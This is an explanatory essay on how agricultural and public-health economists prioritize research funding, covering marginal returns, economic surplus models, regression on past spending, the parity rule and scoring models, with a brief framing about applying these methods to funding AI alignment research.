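# Research Prioritization Methods from Agriculture and Public Health, and Their Use in Alignment Funding

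## What does it mean to fund research by its marginal return?

Research prioritization means deciding which research to fund when there is more worthwhile research than money. Economists have studied it longest in agriculture. In the late 1940s, scholars at the U.S. Department of Agriculture and the University of Chicago began to find that added land, labor, capital and operating inputs explained only part of the growth in American farm output. They linked much of the rest to technical change, and technical change to agricultural research. By the early 1970s, economists were using methods that had measured the payoffs of past research to plan new budgets. Vernon Ruttan, an economist at the University of Minnesota, tells this history in the foreword to *Science under Scarcity* (1995), a handbook of the resulting methods by Alston, Norton and Pardey. Health agencies face the same problem when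 choosing which research on illness to fund. Funders of AI alignment, the research meant to make AI systems reliably act as intended, also face it, but with far less data.

A research portfolio is the set of research efforts that one funder supports from one budget. It is usually divided into programs, which are long-running commitments to broad areas such as improving cassava, and each program contains projects with a fixed duration and a specific target. The major donors to the CGIAR, a global partnership of agricultural research centers, have historically divided money among programs and left the choice of projects to the scientists in charge. *Multidimensional impacts from international agricultural research* (Fuglie, Wiebe, Sulser and colleagues, 2022) describes an efficient portfolio as one that "achieves the greatest impact on desired outcomes given available funding."

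Economists disagree about whether programs or projects need formal analysis more. Alston and colleagues favor it for programs but distrust it for projects, partly because fine-tuning may cost more than it saves and close management can stifle scientists. *Quantitative Analysis to Inform Priorities for International Agricultural Research* (Fuglie, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) recommends simple rules for programs and a full cost-benefit analysis for projects, mainly because the people inside a program are currently the ones who know what a new technology would cost and what might keep farmers from using it.

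### The average dollar and the next dollar

Funding research by its marginal return means giving the next dollar to the program where it will produce the most benefit. That may not be the program with the highest average return, which is total benefit divided by total spending. Suppose program A has returned $50 in benefits for every dollar spent so far, because its early money paid for a great discovery, and program B has returned $5. If the next dollar will return $2 in A and $4 in B, it should go to B. A's discovery will remain whichever program gets the new money, so it has no bearing on the choice.

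The average and marginal returns differ because research usually shows diminishing returns. A program that picks its best projects first has weaker ones left when more money arrives. Alston and colleagues point out that if returns did not diminish, a funder might do better to concentrate on a few programs. The marginal return is the right figure for deciding whether to increase or cut a program's budget, but a funder deciding whether to close program A altogether should use the average return on its whole budget, because closing it would lose everything the program would go on to produce.

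The same reasoning applies to money already in the budget. Moving $1 million from A to B sacrifices about $2 million in benefits and gains about $4 million. As the transfers continue, A loses its weakest projects and its marginal return rises, while B funds weaker projects than before and its marginal return falls. Once both returns reach, say, $3 per dollar, no further transfer helps. A budget is well divided when the last dollar spent in each area returns the same amount, which economists call the equal-margins rule.

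Let Bᵢ(xᵢ) be the benefit from spending xᵢ on program i. The funder wants to maximize the total benefit from a fixed budget. With diminishing returns, the best allocation has Bᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every program that receives money, where Bᵢ′ is the marginal return and λ is the benefit that one more dollar of total budget would add. A program whose first dollar would return less than λ gets nothing.

*Optimizing the Allocation of Agricultural R&D Funding* (Roseboom, Diederen and Kuyvenhoven, 2003) quantifies the rule with a model of farm research in the early 1980s. It compares developed with developing countries, then uses the two groups as stand-ins for large commercial farmers and poor smallholders.

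| | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Actual budget (1985 international dollars) | $4.81 billion | $4.41 billion |
| Average return | 58.4% | 72.0% |
| Marginal return | 20% | 40% |
| Efficient budget | $3.55 billion | $5.67 billion |
| Average return after the change | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Marginal return after the change | 31.8% | 31.8% |

Under the actual budgets, average and marginal returns are both higher in developing countries. After the change, marginal returns are equal, but the average return is higher in developed countries, so a funder who followed averages would move money back to them. If both groups instead spent the same percentage of their farm output on research, the marginal project would return 61.4% in developed countries and 22.6% in developing ones, a wider gap than the actual one.

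Correcting the split gains less than the gap in marginal returns might suggest, because the advantage of moving money shrinks as more is moved. It starts at 20 percentage points and falls to zero, averaging roughly 10 points across the $1.26 billion or so that moves. The gain is therefore about $128 million, or 2.1% of total net benefits. Roseboom and colleagues conclude that the division between the groups was already close to the optimum, and that poor choice of projects caused a larger loss. Their figures are best taken as an illustration, because they inferred each group's range of possible projects from published returns on past work, and assumed that all projects cost the same and that past returns differed from expected ones only by chance.

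In practice, funders also cannot reallocate money freely. Scientists need retraining and new laboratories take time to reach full use, and Alston and colleagues note that rapid change tends to cost more than slow change. They add that unfinished work may deserve more money even in a low-priority program, because stopping would forfeit the benefits of what the funder has already spent. The last dollars spent on a nearly complete project can therefore have a very high marginal return.

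### Putting benefits on one scale

*Investment in Agricultural Research* (Scobie, 1984) gives a simple example of two research strategies that cost $10 million each. One adds $50 million to the value of farm output and the other adds $80 million, so money should shift toward the second. Scobie's conclusion assumes that both results take equally long to arrive, that farmers adopt them at the same rate, and that the risks are equal. Programs rarely meet all these conditions, but economists still compare them using a small set of standard measures.

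Discounting converts future benefits into today's money. At an annual discount rate r, a benefit of B dollars arriving in t years is worth B/(1 + r)ᵗ now. At 5%, $100 due in 20 years is worth about $38 today, and at 10% it is worth about $15.

Net present value (NPV) is a project's total discounted benefits minus its total discounted costs. Suppose a project costs $1 million now and yields $3 million in ten years. At a 5% discount rate, the $3 million is worth $1.84 million today, so the NPV is $0.84 million. At 12%, it is worth slightly less than $1 million today, so the NPV is negative.

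The benefit-cost ratio (BCR) is discounted benefits divided by discounted costs, which here is 1.84 at the 5% rate. NPV tends to be large for large programs whether or not they use money well, and the BCR corrects for this.

The internal rate of return (IRR) is the discount rate at which discounted benefits equal discounted costs. The same project has an IRR of about 11.6%, so it is worth funding if the money could not earn more elsewhere. The IRR ranks projects regardless of size, but it is misleading when returns are very high because it assumes that benefits can be reinvested at the same rate.

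When calculated for a whole program, any of these measures gives its average return. To get the marginal return with the same measure, an analyst has to compare the program at its present budget and at a slightly larger one, counting only the additional costs and benefits.

The estimated return on research depends a good deal on the discount rate. Alston and colleagues reject the practice of raising the rate to allow for uncertainty, because they think uncertainty belongs in the estimates of costs and benefits themselves. They also doubt the practice of lowering it to give more weight to future generations, because they think there are usually cheaper ways to help those generations than changing which farm research gets funded.

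Health funders often use a different unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition judged to take away a fifth of full health counts as 2. Funders can then compare programs by the DALYs each one prevents per dollar, without first putting a price on life.

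Estimates also differ in when analysts make them. An ex post estimate measures the return after the research is complete, while an ex ante estimate forecasts it beforehand. The marginal return on the next dollar is always an ex ante estimate, because nobody has spent that dollar yet, but most of the hard evidence is ex post and describes averages. Funders therefore assume that similar research will perform similarly, which Fuglie and colleagues consider reasonable but not assured. They add that an ex ante estimate is also useful after the decision, because it gives managers a baseline that a later ex post study can use to show which programs fell short.

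Since research can fail, an ex ante return is an expected value: the sum of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A project with a 1-in-20 chance of returning $100 per dollar, and otherwise nothing, has an expected return of $5 per dollar. A funder who asks scientists only for the most likely outcome will undervalue projects like this one, whose most likely return is zero.

Alston and colleagues generally do not count the risk itself against such a project. They follow an argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind that a government with many independent investments can ignore the riskiness of each and seek the highest expected return, because gains and losses largely cancel out. The argument is weaker when the investments' outcomes are correlated, or when the research concerns a crop that much of the national income depends on.

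### Three questions for any research budget

Ruttan argued in *Agricultural Research Policy* (1982) that every method of allocating research money, however informal, involves judging both how likely funding for a particular commodity, problem or discipline is to advance knowledge or technology, and what that advance would be worth to society.

He assigned the two questions to different people. Only scientists at the leading edge of a problem can speak with authority about the first. The second calls for formal social and economic analysis, and a scientist's intuition about it deserves no more trust than a budget planner's intuition about plant genetics. But the scientists best placed to judge a program's prospects often have a stake in its budget. Alston and colleagues suggest checking these scientists' forecasts against past experimental results, having peers review them, and later holding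 the forecasters to account for what the program achieved.

Fuglie and colleagues add a third question: does this funder have a unique role, or a compelling reason to do the work itself? Companies, universities, national institutes and farmers also produce innovations, and where they would do the research anyway, a new grant may merely replace their spending. The case for public money is stronger where private firms cannot profit enough from an innovation to fund it, for instance because they cannot protect the intellectual property or farmers cannot afford the product.

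Farm data from the 103 low- and middle-income countries that Fuglie and colleagues studied show that the answers can differ. Rice, with annual production worth about $194 billion, does well on the first two questions. CGIAR research on the crop has produced an estimated $638 billion in benefits since 1960, according to a review they cite. Bananas and plantains are also valuable, at about $26 billion a year, but the same review found only $0.3 billion in benefits from research on them. Part of that difference is due to smaller research budgets, so the low figure does not prove that the next dollar would be wasted. The third question matters for poultry, worth about $111 billion a year, because private companies have already achieved large productivity gains there.

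Multiplying the three answers together gives the marginal return, so the return is zero if any answer is zero. Suppose an extra $1 million would raise the chance of breeding a disease-resistant variety by 2 percentage points, and the variety would be worth $500 million. The expected benefit is $10 million. If there is an even chance that another funder would have supplied the same money for the same work, the benefit attributable to this funder falls to $5 million, or $5 per dollar.

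An alignment agenda is a line of research meant to make AI systems reliably act as intended. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained model's internal computations produce its behavior. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways that people can check systems more capable than themselves. AI control researchers develop safeguards meant to hold even if a system tries to get around them. Alignment theorists study goals and decision-making in the abstract, often with mathematics. Choosing among these agendas is harder than choosing among crops because funders have no comparable record of losses to start from. For rice, Fuglie and colleagues could start from estimated losses to pests and diseases of more than $65 billion a year. AI systems have caused smaller harms, but the worst harm that alignment researchers hope to prevent, a lasting loss of human control over highly capable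 systems, has not occurred.

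## How do agricultural economists estimate what a research program returns?

One of the earliest estimates of a research program's return was for hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing genetically different parent lines to get a more vigorous plant. Serious research on it began in the early 1900s, and farmers first planted it on a large scale in the early 1930s. It yielded about 15% to 20% more than older varieties, according to the economist Zvi Griliches in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960). His earlier paper, *Research Costs and Social Returns* (1958), compared the value of the extra corn with what public and private researchers spent to develop the hybrids.

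He found that each dollar of research had produced a benefit of about $7 a year forever. The present value of a perpetual yearly payment is the payment divided by the discount rate. At a 5% rate, his figure was $7.43 a year, which is worth about $149 today, so he reported a BCR of about 150. At 10%, the BCR was about 70. *Recalibrating the Reported Returns to Agricultural R&D* (Rao, Hurley and Pardey, 2019) recounts these figures but swaps the two discount rates in a footnote. The paper's own formula gives 150 at 5%.

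Griliches also reported an internal rate of return (IRR) of 35% to 40%, at a colleague's suggestion. He disliked this measure because it compounds early spending at the same high rate. At 40% a year, a dollar spent in 1910 grows to about $2,300 by 1933. He preferred to value that dollar at what it would have earned in some other social investment.

Hybrid corn was already a success when Griliches studied it. A funder in 1910 would have had to allow for the chance of failure, and so could not reasonably have expected a ratio as high as 150.

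### The economic surplus method

In their 1995 handbook, Alston and colleagues set out a general way to value such benefits, before or after the research is done. Economic surplus is the gain to producers and consumers together when research lowers the cost of production. Suppose a new variety lets farmers grow a crop more cheaply. They grow more of it and the price falls. Buyers gain from the lower price, and farmers keep whatever part of the saving they do not pass on. In a closed market, where nobody imports or exports the crop, the yearly gain is:

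Gain = K · P · Q · (1 + 0.5 · Z · η), where Z = K · ε / (ε + η)

K is the fall in the cost of producing one unit, averaged over the industry, as a fraction of the original price. P · Q is the value of a year's output before the research. When the price rises by 1%, farmers raise output by ε% (the supply elasticity) and buyers cut their purchases by η% (the demand elasticity). Z is the fraction by which the price falls.

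K · P · Q is the saving on the amount farmers were already growing. The part in brackets adds the gain on the extra output, which is tiny when K is small. Consumers receive Z/K of the total, and farmers receive the rest.

### Where the numbers come from

K is the cost saving on farms that use the new technology, multiplied by the share of output those farms produce and by the probability that the research succeeds. Different people can supply each number.

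| Number | Usual source | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Value of yearly output (P · Q) | Price and production statistics | $1 billion |
| Cost saving for adopters | Scientists' yield forecasts, which economists convert into costs | 10% |
| Probability of success | Scientists | 50% |
| Adoption | Extension workers, who advise farmers on new methods | 40% of output |
| Elasticities (ε and η) | Economists' estimates | 1 and 0.5 |
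| Research costs | Administrative records and scientists | $5 million a year |

The cost saving is the hardest quantity to estimate. Scientists find yields much easier to forecast than costs, so economists usually have to convert a yield forecast into a cost saving. The basic method is to divide the percentage gain in yield by the supply elasticity. A 10% yield gain is therefore a 10% cost saving if the elasticity is 1, a 100% saving if it is 0.1, and a 1% saving if it is 10. Alston and colleagues suggest using an elasticity of 1 when there is no good estimate.

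The economist then subtracts the cost of any additional inputs. Suppose a variety yields 30% more but needs fertilizer that raises the cost of each hectare by 13%. Because the harvest is larger, the fertilizer adds only 10% to the cost of a tonne, which leaves a saving of 20% if ε is 1. Yield gains also tend to be larger on experimental plots than on working farms, so they usually need to be scaled down.

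Economists should compare yields with the research to yields without it, which may differ from today's yields. If a plant disease would have cut the harvest from 4 tonnes per hectare to 3.6, a program that holds it at 4 has raised yields by 11%, even though harvests before and after the program are the same.

Economists also have to define "success". Alston and colleagues report that some scientists have taken it to mean completing the experimental trials, which may have no economic value. They prefer to ask for the lowest, most likely and highest yield gains, and separately for the smallest gain that would make a variety worth selling. If the three forecasts are 0%, 6% and 12%, and farmers will not switch for less than 6%, a triangular distribution gives a 50% chance of success and an average gain of 8% when the research succeeds.

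New technology takes time to spread among farms and often never reaches many of them. Hybrid corn spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and Griliches described each region's S-shaped curve by its starting date, speed and ceiling. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that share until after 1948. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30% to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota. Griliches traced much of the variation to profit. Seed companies went first to the regions with the largest markets, and farmers switched fastest where hybrids added the most bushels per acre.

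For technology that does not exist yet, an analyst can draw a similar curve from three guesses. Alston and colleagues suggest assuming very low adoption in the first year, perhaps 1%, then asking extension workers to estimate the maximum adoption rate and the number of years it will take to reach half of it.

### A worked example

With the values in the table, K is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 2%. The price falls by Z, which is 0.02 × 1/1.5, or about 1.3%. The gain is $20 million × 1.0033, or about $20.1 million a year. Consumers receive about $13.4 million of it and farmers about $6.7 million.

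Suppose the program costs $5 million a year for ten years and produces gains from year 11 to year 30. By then, pests have overcome the new variety or a better one has replaced it.

| | 5% discount rate | 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of costs | $38.6 million | $30.7 million |
| Present value of benefits | $153.5 million | $65.9 million |
| BCR | 4.0 | 2.1 |

The IRR is about 17%. These figures already account for the 50% chance that the research fails and produces no benefits, so the BCR if the research succeeds is twice as high.

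The elasticities hardly affect the total gain. Raising η from 0.5 to 2 adds less than $0.1 million a year but reduces the consumers' share from two-thirds to one-third. If the country exported the crop and were too small to affect the world price, farmers would receive the entire gain of about $20.2 million.

The timing of adoption matters much more. In the example, adoption jumps to 40% in year 11. If it instead climbed in equal steps from 4% in year 11 to 40% in year 20, the BCR would be 2.8 at the 5% rate and 1.3 at 10%.

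The result is just as sensitive to which farmers save money. The formula assumes that costs fall by the same number of dollars per tonne for everyone, which economists call a parallel shift in supply. If the saving is instead largest for the highest-cost producers and shrinks to nothing for the lowest-cost ones, the total gain is only about $10 million a year and the BCR at 5% falls to 2.0. Consumers still gain $13.4 million because the price falls by the same amount, so farmers as a group lose more than $3 million. Alston and colleagues consider the parallel shift a very important assumption that affects the total far more than the elasticities do.

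The BCR of 4.0 is an average return. If an extra $0.5 million a year raised the probability of success from 50% to 52%, the yearly gain would rise by about $0.8 million. The marginal return, which is the BCR on the extra money, would then be 1.6 at a 5% discount rate.

Scientists may find it hard to say how a small change in budget would affect their chances of success. Alston and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which Scobie and Jacobsen first asked scientists how much a program could spend productively if money were unlimited, and what it would then achieve. Spending beyond that amount would add little, so scientists can use it as a benchmark for judging realistic budgets.

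### Regression on past spending

Economists can estimate the return on completed research from historical data, without asking anyone for K. They use regression, a statistical technique for measuring how one quantity varies with others, to relate farm productivity to past research spending while accounting for other influences such as weather.

Alston, Andersen and colleagues (2010) published a major study of this kind, *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research*. They assembled productivity figures for 48 U.S. states from 1949 to 2002, and figures on public spending on research and extension since 1890. Productivity means output per unit of all inputs combined, including land, labor and machinery. It grew by 1.78% a year between 1949 and 2002, and by the end American farms were producing 2.6 times as much as in 1949 with slightly fewer inputs.

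To link the two sets of figures, the researchers turned each state's spending into a "knowledge stock," a weighted sum of what it had spent over the previous 50 years:

Sₜ = b₀Rₜ + b₁Rₜ₋₁ + … + b₅₀Rₜ₋₅₀

Rₜ is spending in year t, and the weights b₀ to b₅₀ add up to 1. They follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that can rise slowly to a peak and then decline. The researchers estimated its shape from the data, so the effective lag could be shorter than 50 years.

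They also accounted for research done elsewhere by giving each state a second stock, made up of other states' research and federal research, weighted by how closely the mix of farm products matches its own. The weight is 1 between two states with identical mixes, and 0 between a state that produces only milk and one that produces only oranges.

Across states, the benefit-cost ratio averaged 21 for benefits within the state that did the research, and 32 when benefits to other states were included. About a third of the gains therefore went to states that had not paid for the research. The corresponding internal rates of return were 9% to 10% a year after inflation.

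A research program can have both an IRR of 10% and a BCR above 20 if its benefits take decades to arrive. Suppose $1 of research produces a single benefit of $10.

| Benefit arrives after | BCR at 5% | BCR at 10% | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.1 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 25 years | 3.0 | 0.9 | 10% |

At a 10% discount rate, the longer delay turns a good investment into a slightly losing one.

The assumed lag also affects which spending gets the credit. An economist who assumes research affects farm output for at most 20 years will attribute all the research gains of 1990 to spending since 1970. If work from the 1950s was still contributing, the later spending will look more productive than it was.

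A program's spending changes slowly, so no regression can reliably separate the effect of the 1960 budget from that of the 1961 budget. This makes it impractical to estimate the length of the lag from the data by fitting a separate weight for every year. Griliches advised in 1979 that economists choose a plausible shape for the lag in advance and "not … expect the data to answer such fine questions." Alston, Andersen and colleagues quote this passage in defense of their own restrictions.

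More recent work favors long lags in agriculture. Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, tested the main alternatives on long-run U.S. farm data. They rejected the lag structures most common in studies of industrial research and preferred a 50-year gamma distribution. Alston, Pardey and colleagues (2023), in *Slow Magic*, argue that many studies overlook the years it takes to create a technology and bring it to market, and the years it then takes to spread.

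Economists can use a fitted regression model to simulate the effect of one more dollar of spending, which is useful to a funder interested in marginal returns. But the simulated dollar is a past one, usually spent across a whole research system, so the result gives little guidance on whether to expand work on a particular crop. Economists also risk giving public research too much credit. The 1995 handbook warns that private research, better irrigation and education, and economies of scale also raise measured productivity.

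### A forecast for 2022 to 2056

Economists can also project such relationships forward to estimate the return on research not yet done. Rosegrant, Wong and colleagues (2023) did so in *Benefit–Cost Analysis of Increased Funding for Agricultural Research and Development*, written for the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that compares development policies by their BCRs. They considered spending an average of $5.2 billion more a year on agricultural research in developing countries over 35 years. Just over half would go to the CGIAR centers, a quarter to national research systems, and the rest to faster breeding methods and private research. They expected CGIAR and the national systems to spend a total of about $10.5 billion a year without the increase.

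The study assumed that a 1% increase in the stock of knowledge raises yield growth by 0.2% for CGIAR research, 0.23% for national research and 0.14% for private research. Each year's research has its largest effect after ten years and none after 20. A model of world food markets then converted the higher yields into prices, output and economic surplus. At an 8% discount rate, the costs come to $61 billion and the benefits to about $2.1 trillion, for a benefit-cost ratio (BCR) of 33.

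Rosegrant and colleagues also added the parts of the package in stages, which comes closer to showing marginal returns. The extra CGIAR funding alone returns $29 per dollar. Once CGIAR and national research are both funded, adding money for faster breeding returns $90 per dollar, and adding private research last returns $23. But each stage pays for a different kind of work, so none of these figures shows what one more dollar would return within CGIAR.

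The costs include only research spending. Rosegrant and colleagues assumed that farmers' own costs would not change overall, since some new technologies need more inputs and others save labor or fertilizer. They also left out environmental benefits, but estimated that counting the value of forests spared from farming would raise the benefit-cost ratio by 20% to 40%. They tested several other assumptions one at a time.

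| Change to the central estimate | BCR |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Discount rate of 5% | 43 |
| Discount rate of 3% | 52 |
| Benefits counted until 2072 | 39 |
| Research lag twice as long | 18 |
| Yield gains treated as equal percentage cuts in cost | 13 |

The two reductions at the bottom of the table deserve the most weight. American evidence supports a lag of 40 years or more, with benefits peaking at around 20, so the central estimate may count benefits much too early. The lowest figure came from a reviewer's objection to how the model converts yield gains into cost savings. The model treats a 10% yield gain as 10% more output at the same cost, which is equivalent to a 10% cut in unit cost only if the supply elasticity is 1. When supply is less elastic, the same yield gain counts as a larger cost saving, and the estimated benefits grow. If both corrections are right and their effects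 multiply, the BCR is about 7.

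## How do agricultural funders divide a budget among programs?

The equal-margins rule requires a funder to know how each program's benefits would change with its budget, and few funders know this for dozens of crops. Many instead start from last year's budgets and adjust them slightly, which Alston and colleagues call precedence. Precedence gives researchers continuity, and it can make sense where a program's accumulated skills make further money unusually productive. But under this approach, programs that have run out of good ideas keep their funding, and new fields struggle to get any.

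The parity rule, which economists also call congruence, is a simple alternative. Each program gets a share of the budget equal to its share of the value at stake, which in agriculture usually means the yearly value of the commodity the program studies. If a country's maize harvest is worth twice as much as its cassava harvest, maize research gets twice as much money as cassava research.

### Deriving the parity rule

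Let Vᵢ be the value of commodity i and xᵢ the budget for research on it. Suppose the benefit of that research is proportional to Vᵢ · ln(xᵢ). On this curve each doubling of the budget adds the same benefit, so the marginal return falls as spending grows and is proportional to Vᵢ/xᵢ. The equal-margins rule requires Vᵢ/xᵢ to have the same value, λ, in every program, which means that xᵢ = Vᵢ/λ. Since the budgets must add up to the total budget B, λ equals ΣV/B, and therefore:

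xᵢ/B = Vᵢ/ΣV

Each program's best budget share is its share of total value, as the parity rule requires. This result depends on benefit growing with the logarithm of spending. If benefit is instead proportional to Vᵢ · √xᵢ, the marginal return is proportional to Vᵢ/√xᵢ, which is equal across programs only when √xᵢ is proportional to Vᵢ. Budget shares should then be proportional to Vᵢ². The table divides $30 million between two crops, one worth twice as much as the other.

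| Benefit is proportional to | Shares follow | Larger crop | Smaller crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V · ln(x) | V | $20 million | $10 million |
| V · x^(1/2) | V² | $24 million | $6 million |
| V · x^(3/4) | V⁴ | $28.2 million | $1.8 million |

The more slowly returns diminish, the more a funder should concentrate its budget on the larger crop. Nobody knows the true curve for most programs, but a wrong guess may reduce the total benefit only slightly. If a funder follows parity when the square-root curve is correct, the total benefit is about 1% below the maximum. If the curve in the last row is correct, it is about 6% below.

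Misjudging the prospects of the research can lose more benefit. Suppose two crops are equally valuable, but a given research budget produces three times as much benefit when spent on the first as on the second. On the square-root curve, the first should get 90% of the money. A funder who looks only at crop values will split the budget equally and lose about 11% of the possible benefit.

In *Modeling impacts of faster productivity growth to inform the CGIAR initiative* (2021), Wiebe, Sulser and colleagues state the two assumptions behind the parity rule: research opportunities are equally good in every commodity, and an innovation's value is proportional to the value of the commodity. Ruttan thought neither was likely to be true, but he still recommended starting from parity and explicitly justifying every departure from it. Alston and colleagues expect parity to be a poor decision rule, and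 would use it mainly to find commodities that get little research money relative to their value and ask why.

### Parity in 103 countries

Fuglie and colleagues applied the rule to most of the crops, livestock and farmed fish that smallholders produce in 103 low- and middle-income countries. They valued average 2017–2019 output at global average prices, which came to about $1.34 trillion a year. Cereals make up 23.3% of this value, so parity would give them the same share of the research budget. Roots, tubers and bananas would get 9.3%.

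A funder who cares most about poverty can weight each commodity's value by the poverty rate where it is produced. Fuglie and colleagues multiplied the value of each commodity in each country by the share of people there who live on less than $1.90 a day, and summed the results across countries. A crop worth $10 billion counts as $4 billion in a country where 40% of people are that poor, and as $0.5 billion where 5% are. The weighting lowers cereals' share slightly, to 21.8%, and raises the share of roots, tubers and bananas to 16.1%, because these crops matter most in sub-Saharan Africa.

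More than half of that increase goes to yams, sweet potatoes, bananas and plantains. Fuglie and colleagues found limited evidence that past research on any of these crops had achieved much. Most of the rest goes to cassava, and past CGIAR research on cassava has produced benefits of at least $100 billion.

The weights depend on an assumption about who benefits. Wiebe and colleagues argue that poor and better-off people eat similar amounts of staple foods, so the share of the benefits reaching poor people should roughly match the poverty rate. This is plausible for the 20 food crops they studied, but less so for the meat and fruit that Fuglie and colleagues added, because poor households can afford less of those foods.

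Alston and colleagues object more broadly to such weights because research is a blunt and often costly way to redistribute income, and a government may be able to help poor people more cheaply through taxes and subsidies. A funder that pays only for research can't use those alternatives, but it can at least calculate how much its weights reduce total income.

### Simulating a 25% yield gain

Current market value may be a poor guide to the value of research that takes a decade or more to reach farms. Fuglie and colleagues therefore also used IMPACT, the International Food Policy Research Institute's computer model of national and world food markets. When a crop's yields rise in the model, its price falls, and farmers and consumers change what they grow and eat. A linked model of the whole economy estimates the effect on national incomes.

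In the baseline, the researchers held all yields at their 2010 levels until 2030. They then raised yields in the 103 countries by 25% for one commodity group at a time and compared the results with the baseline. They applied the parity rule to the simulated gains, so a group producing a tenth of the total gain would get a tenth of the budget. The table shows the budget shares, in percent, for five possible objectives.

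| Commodity group | Production value | Poverty-weighted value | Income | Hunger | Greenhouse gas emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereals | 23.3 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 49.8 | 33.0 |
| Roots, tubers and bananas | 9.3 | 16.1 | 7.9 | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| Fruit and vegetables | 23.7 | 22.5 | 43.6 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| Oilseeds and pulses | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 24.2 |
| Livestock | 28.2 | 23.2 | 12.6 | 0 | 33.9 |
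| Cash crops such as coffee and cotton | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Farmed fish and forage crops | 5.4 | 3.0 | – | – | – |

A funder trying to raise incomes would give 43.6% of its money to fruit and vegetables, but one trying to reduce hunger would give them 11.8%. Higher yields of these crops add about $685 billion to income, twice as much as higher cereal yields, probably because demand for fruit and vegetables is growing fast. But they take only 38 million people out of risk of hunger, compared with 160 million for higher cereal yields. Poor households spend so much on cereals that a lower price leaves them with noticeably more money for other food.

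Cereals also do best on nutrition, which may surprise donors who want to move money from staples to fruit and vegetables. Higher cereal yields reduce the number of people at risk of zinc deficiency by about 40 million, compared with under 7 million for higher fruit and vegetable yields. Higher livestock yields slightly increase hunger, because cheaper meat raises demand for animal feed, which makes staple crops more expensive.

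*Multidimensional impacts from international agricultural research*, the journal version of the simulation, argues that the choice of 25% hardly affects the shares, because a larger or smaller yield gain would change every group's results by a similar proportion. This holds only if every group achieves the same gain. Wiebe and colleagues had earlier used the same model to make each crop's yields grow 25% faster than expected. Yields expected to grow by 1% a year grew by 1.25% instead, and were about 4% higher than expected after 15 years. Crops with faster expected growth got a larger boost. In their results, rice added $59 billion to income, wheat $27 billion and maize $21 billion, while bananas and yams added $9 billion each.

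Neither the parity calculation nor the simulation includes research costs. Rice, wheat and maize account for 93% of the value of cereals, so a few large breeding programs could raise yields across most of the group. Fruit and vegetables include tomatoes, onions, citrus, mangoes and many other crops, and each needs its own breeders. If a 25% gain costs three times as much in fruit and vegetables as in cereals, research on fruit and vegetables adds less income per dollar spent, even though the total income gain is twice as large.

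### Choosing projects within a program

Fuglie and colleagues recommend a simple rule, parity, for dividing a budget among programs before any benefit-cost analysis of projects. Donors would then adjust the shares for their objectives, the record of past research and what other funders are doing. From a total budget of $500 million, the program for roots, tubers and bananas would get $46.5 million under simple parity or $80.5 million under the poverty-weighted form. The program's managers would rank possible projects by estimated net present value per dollar of research cost and fund them in that order until the money ran out.

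*Prioritizing international agricultural research investments* (Pemsl, Staver and colleagues, 2022) describes such an analysis, which CGIAR's program on roots, tubers and bananas carried out between 2012 and 2014. The program's researchers first surveyed experts worldwide about what limited production of cassava, bananas, potatoes, sweet potatoes and yams. They then identified research that might solve those problems and estimated its costs and benefits with an economic surplus model under two assumptions about adoption. Lastly, they simulated its effect on poverty. Fuglie and colleagues count 33 projects that went through the full benefit-cost analysis.

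In an earlier case, from the 1990s, scientists and economists at ICRISAT, the CGIAR center for crops of the semi-arid tropics, compared more than 50 possible projects on groundnuts, sorghum, pulses and the management of soil and water. The center had previously set priorities in consultative meetings, which built agreement but did not show what it would give up by choosing one project over another. *Applied participatory priority setting in international agricultural research* (Kelley, Ryan and Patel) describes a framework with four criteria: economic efficiency, equity, sustainability and "internationality."

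Project estimates could also help donors correct the parity shares. If the last project funded in cassava is expected to return more per dollar than the last one in wheat, donors should move money from wheat to cassava, regardless of how much each crop is worth. This works only if both programs estimate returns the same way. Fuglie and colleagues hope there will eventually be enough comparable project studies to do benefit-cost analysis of whole programs.

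Petsakos, Hareau and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing modeling approaches for assessing priorities in international agricultural research*, used potato technologies to test how much such rankings depend on the economic model. They compared the standard economic surplus model, which covers one crop in one country at one time, with a global model that covers many crops and years. They also ran the global model under different future scenarios.

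The data describing each technology determined its rank, and the choice of scenario did not change the ranking. But the estimated size of the benefits varied considerably across scenarios, and leaving out countries that the research did not target greatly overstated it. The overstatement likely arises because extra potatoes from adopting countries lower prices, which can reduce farmers' incomes elsewhere. A manager who only needs to rank potato projects should therefore spend more effort on yield and adoption forecasts than on a complicated model. A donor comparing potatoes with other investments also needs to know the size of the benefits, and the wider model matters for estimating it. Petsakos and colleagues studied only one crop, and they caution that the case for a single-crop model depends on the technologies and objectives being compared.

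All these methods work best for research whose results reach farms fairly directly. IAASTD's *Global Report*, an international assessment of agricultural science, describes them as very useful for choosing among applied projects but of very little use for dividing money between basic and applied research.

### Scoring models

When funders lack the data or staff for an economic surplus study, they often use a scoring model. They list objectives, choose criteria to represent them, and have scientists and officials score each program on each criterion. An analyst then multiplies the scores by weights, adds them up and ranks the programs. American agricultural agencies began using such models in the 1960s, and research systems in Latin America, Africa and Asia later adopted them. Alston and colleagues conclude that most scoring studies, including some of their own, violated basic principles of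 priority setting.

One common fault is double counting. A study for CGIAR's Technical Advisory Committee scored commodities on both production value and usable land area. The two are closely related, so crops grown over large areas could earn credit twice for much the same thing.

Adding the scores is also a mistake when criteria should be multiplied, as with crop value and the chance of success. A project with almost no chance of success can still rank highly if it is for a major crop.

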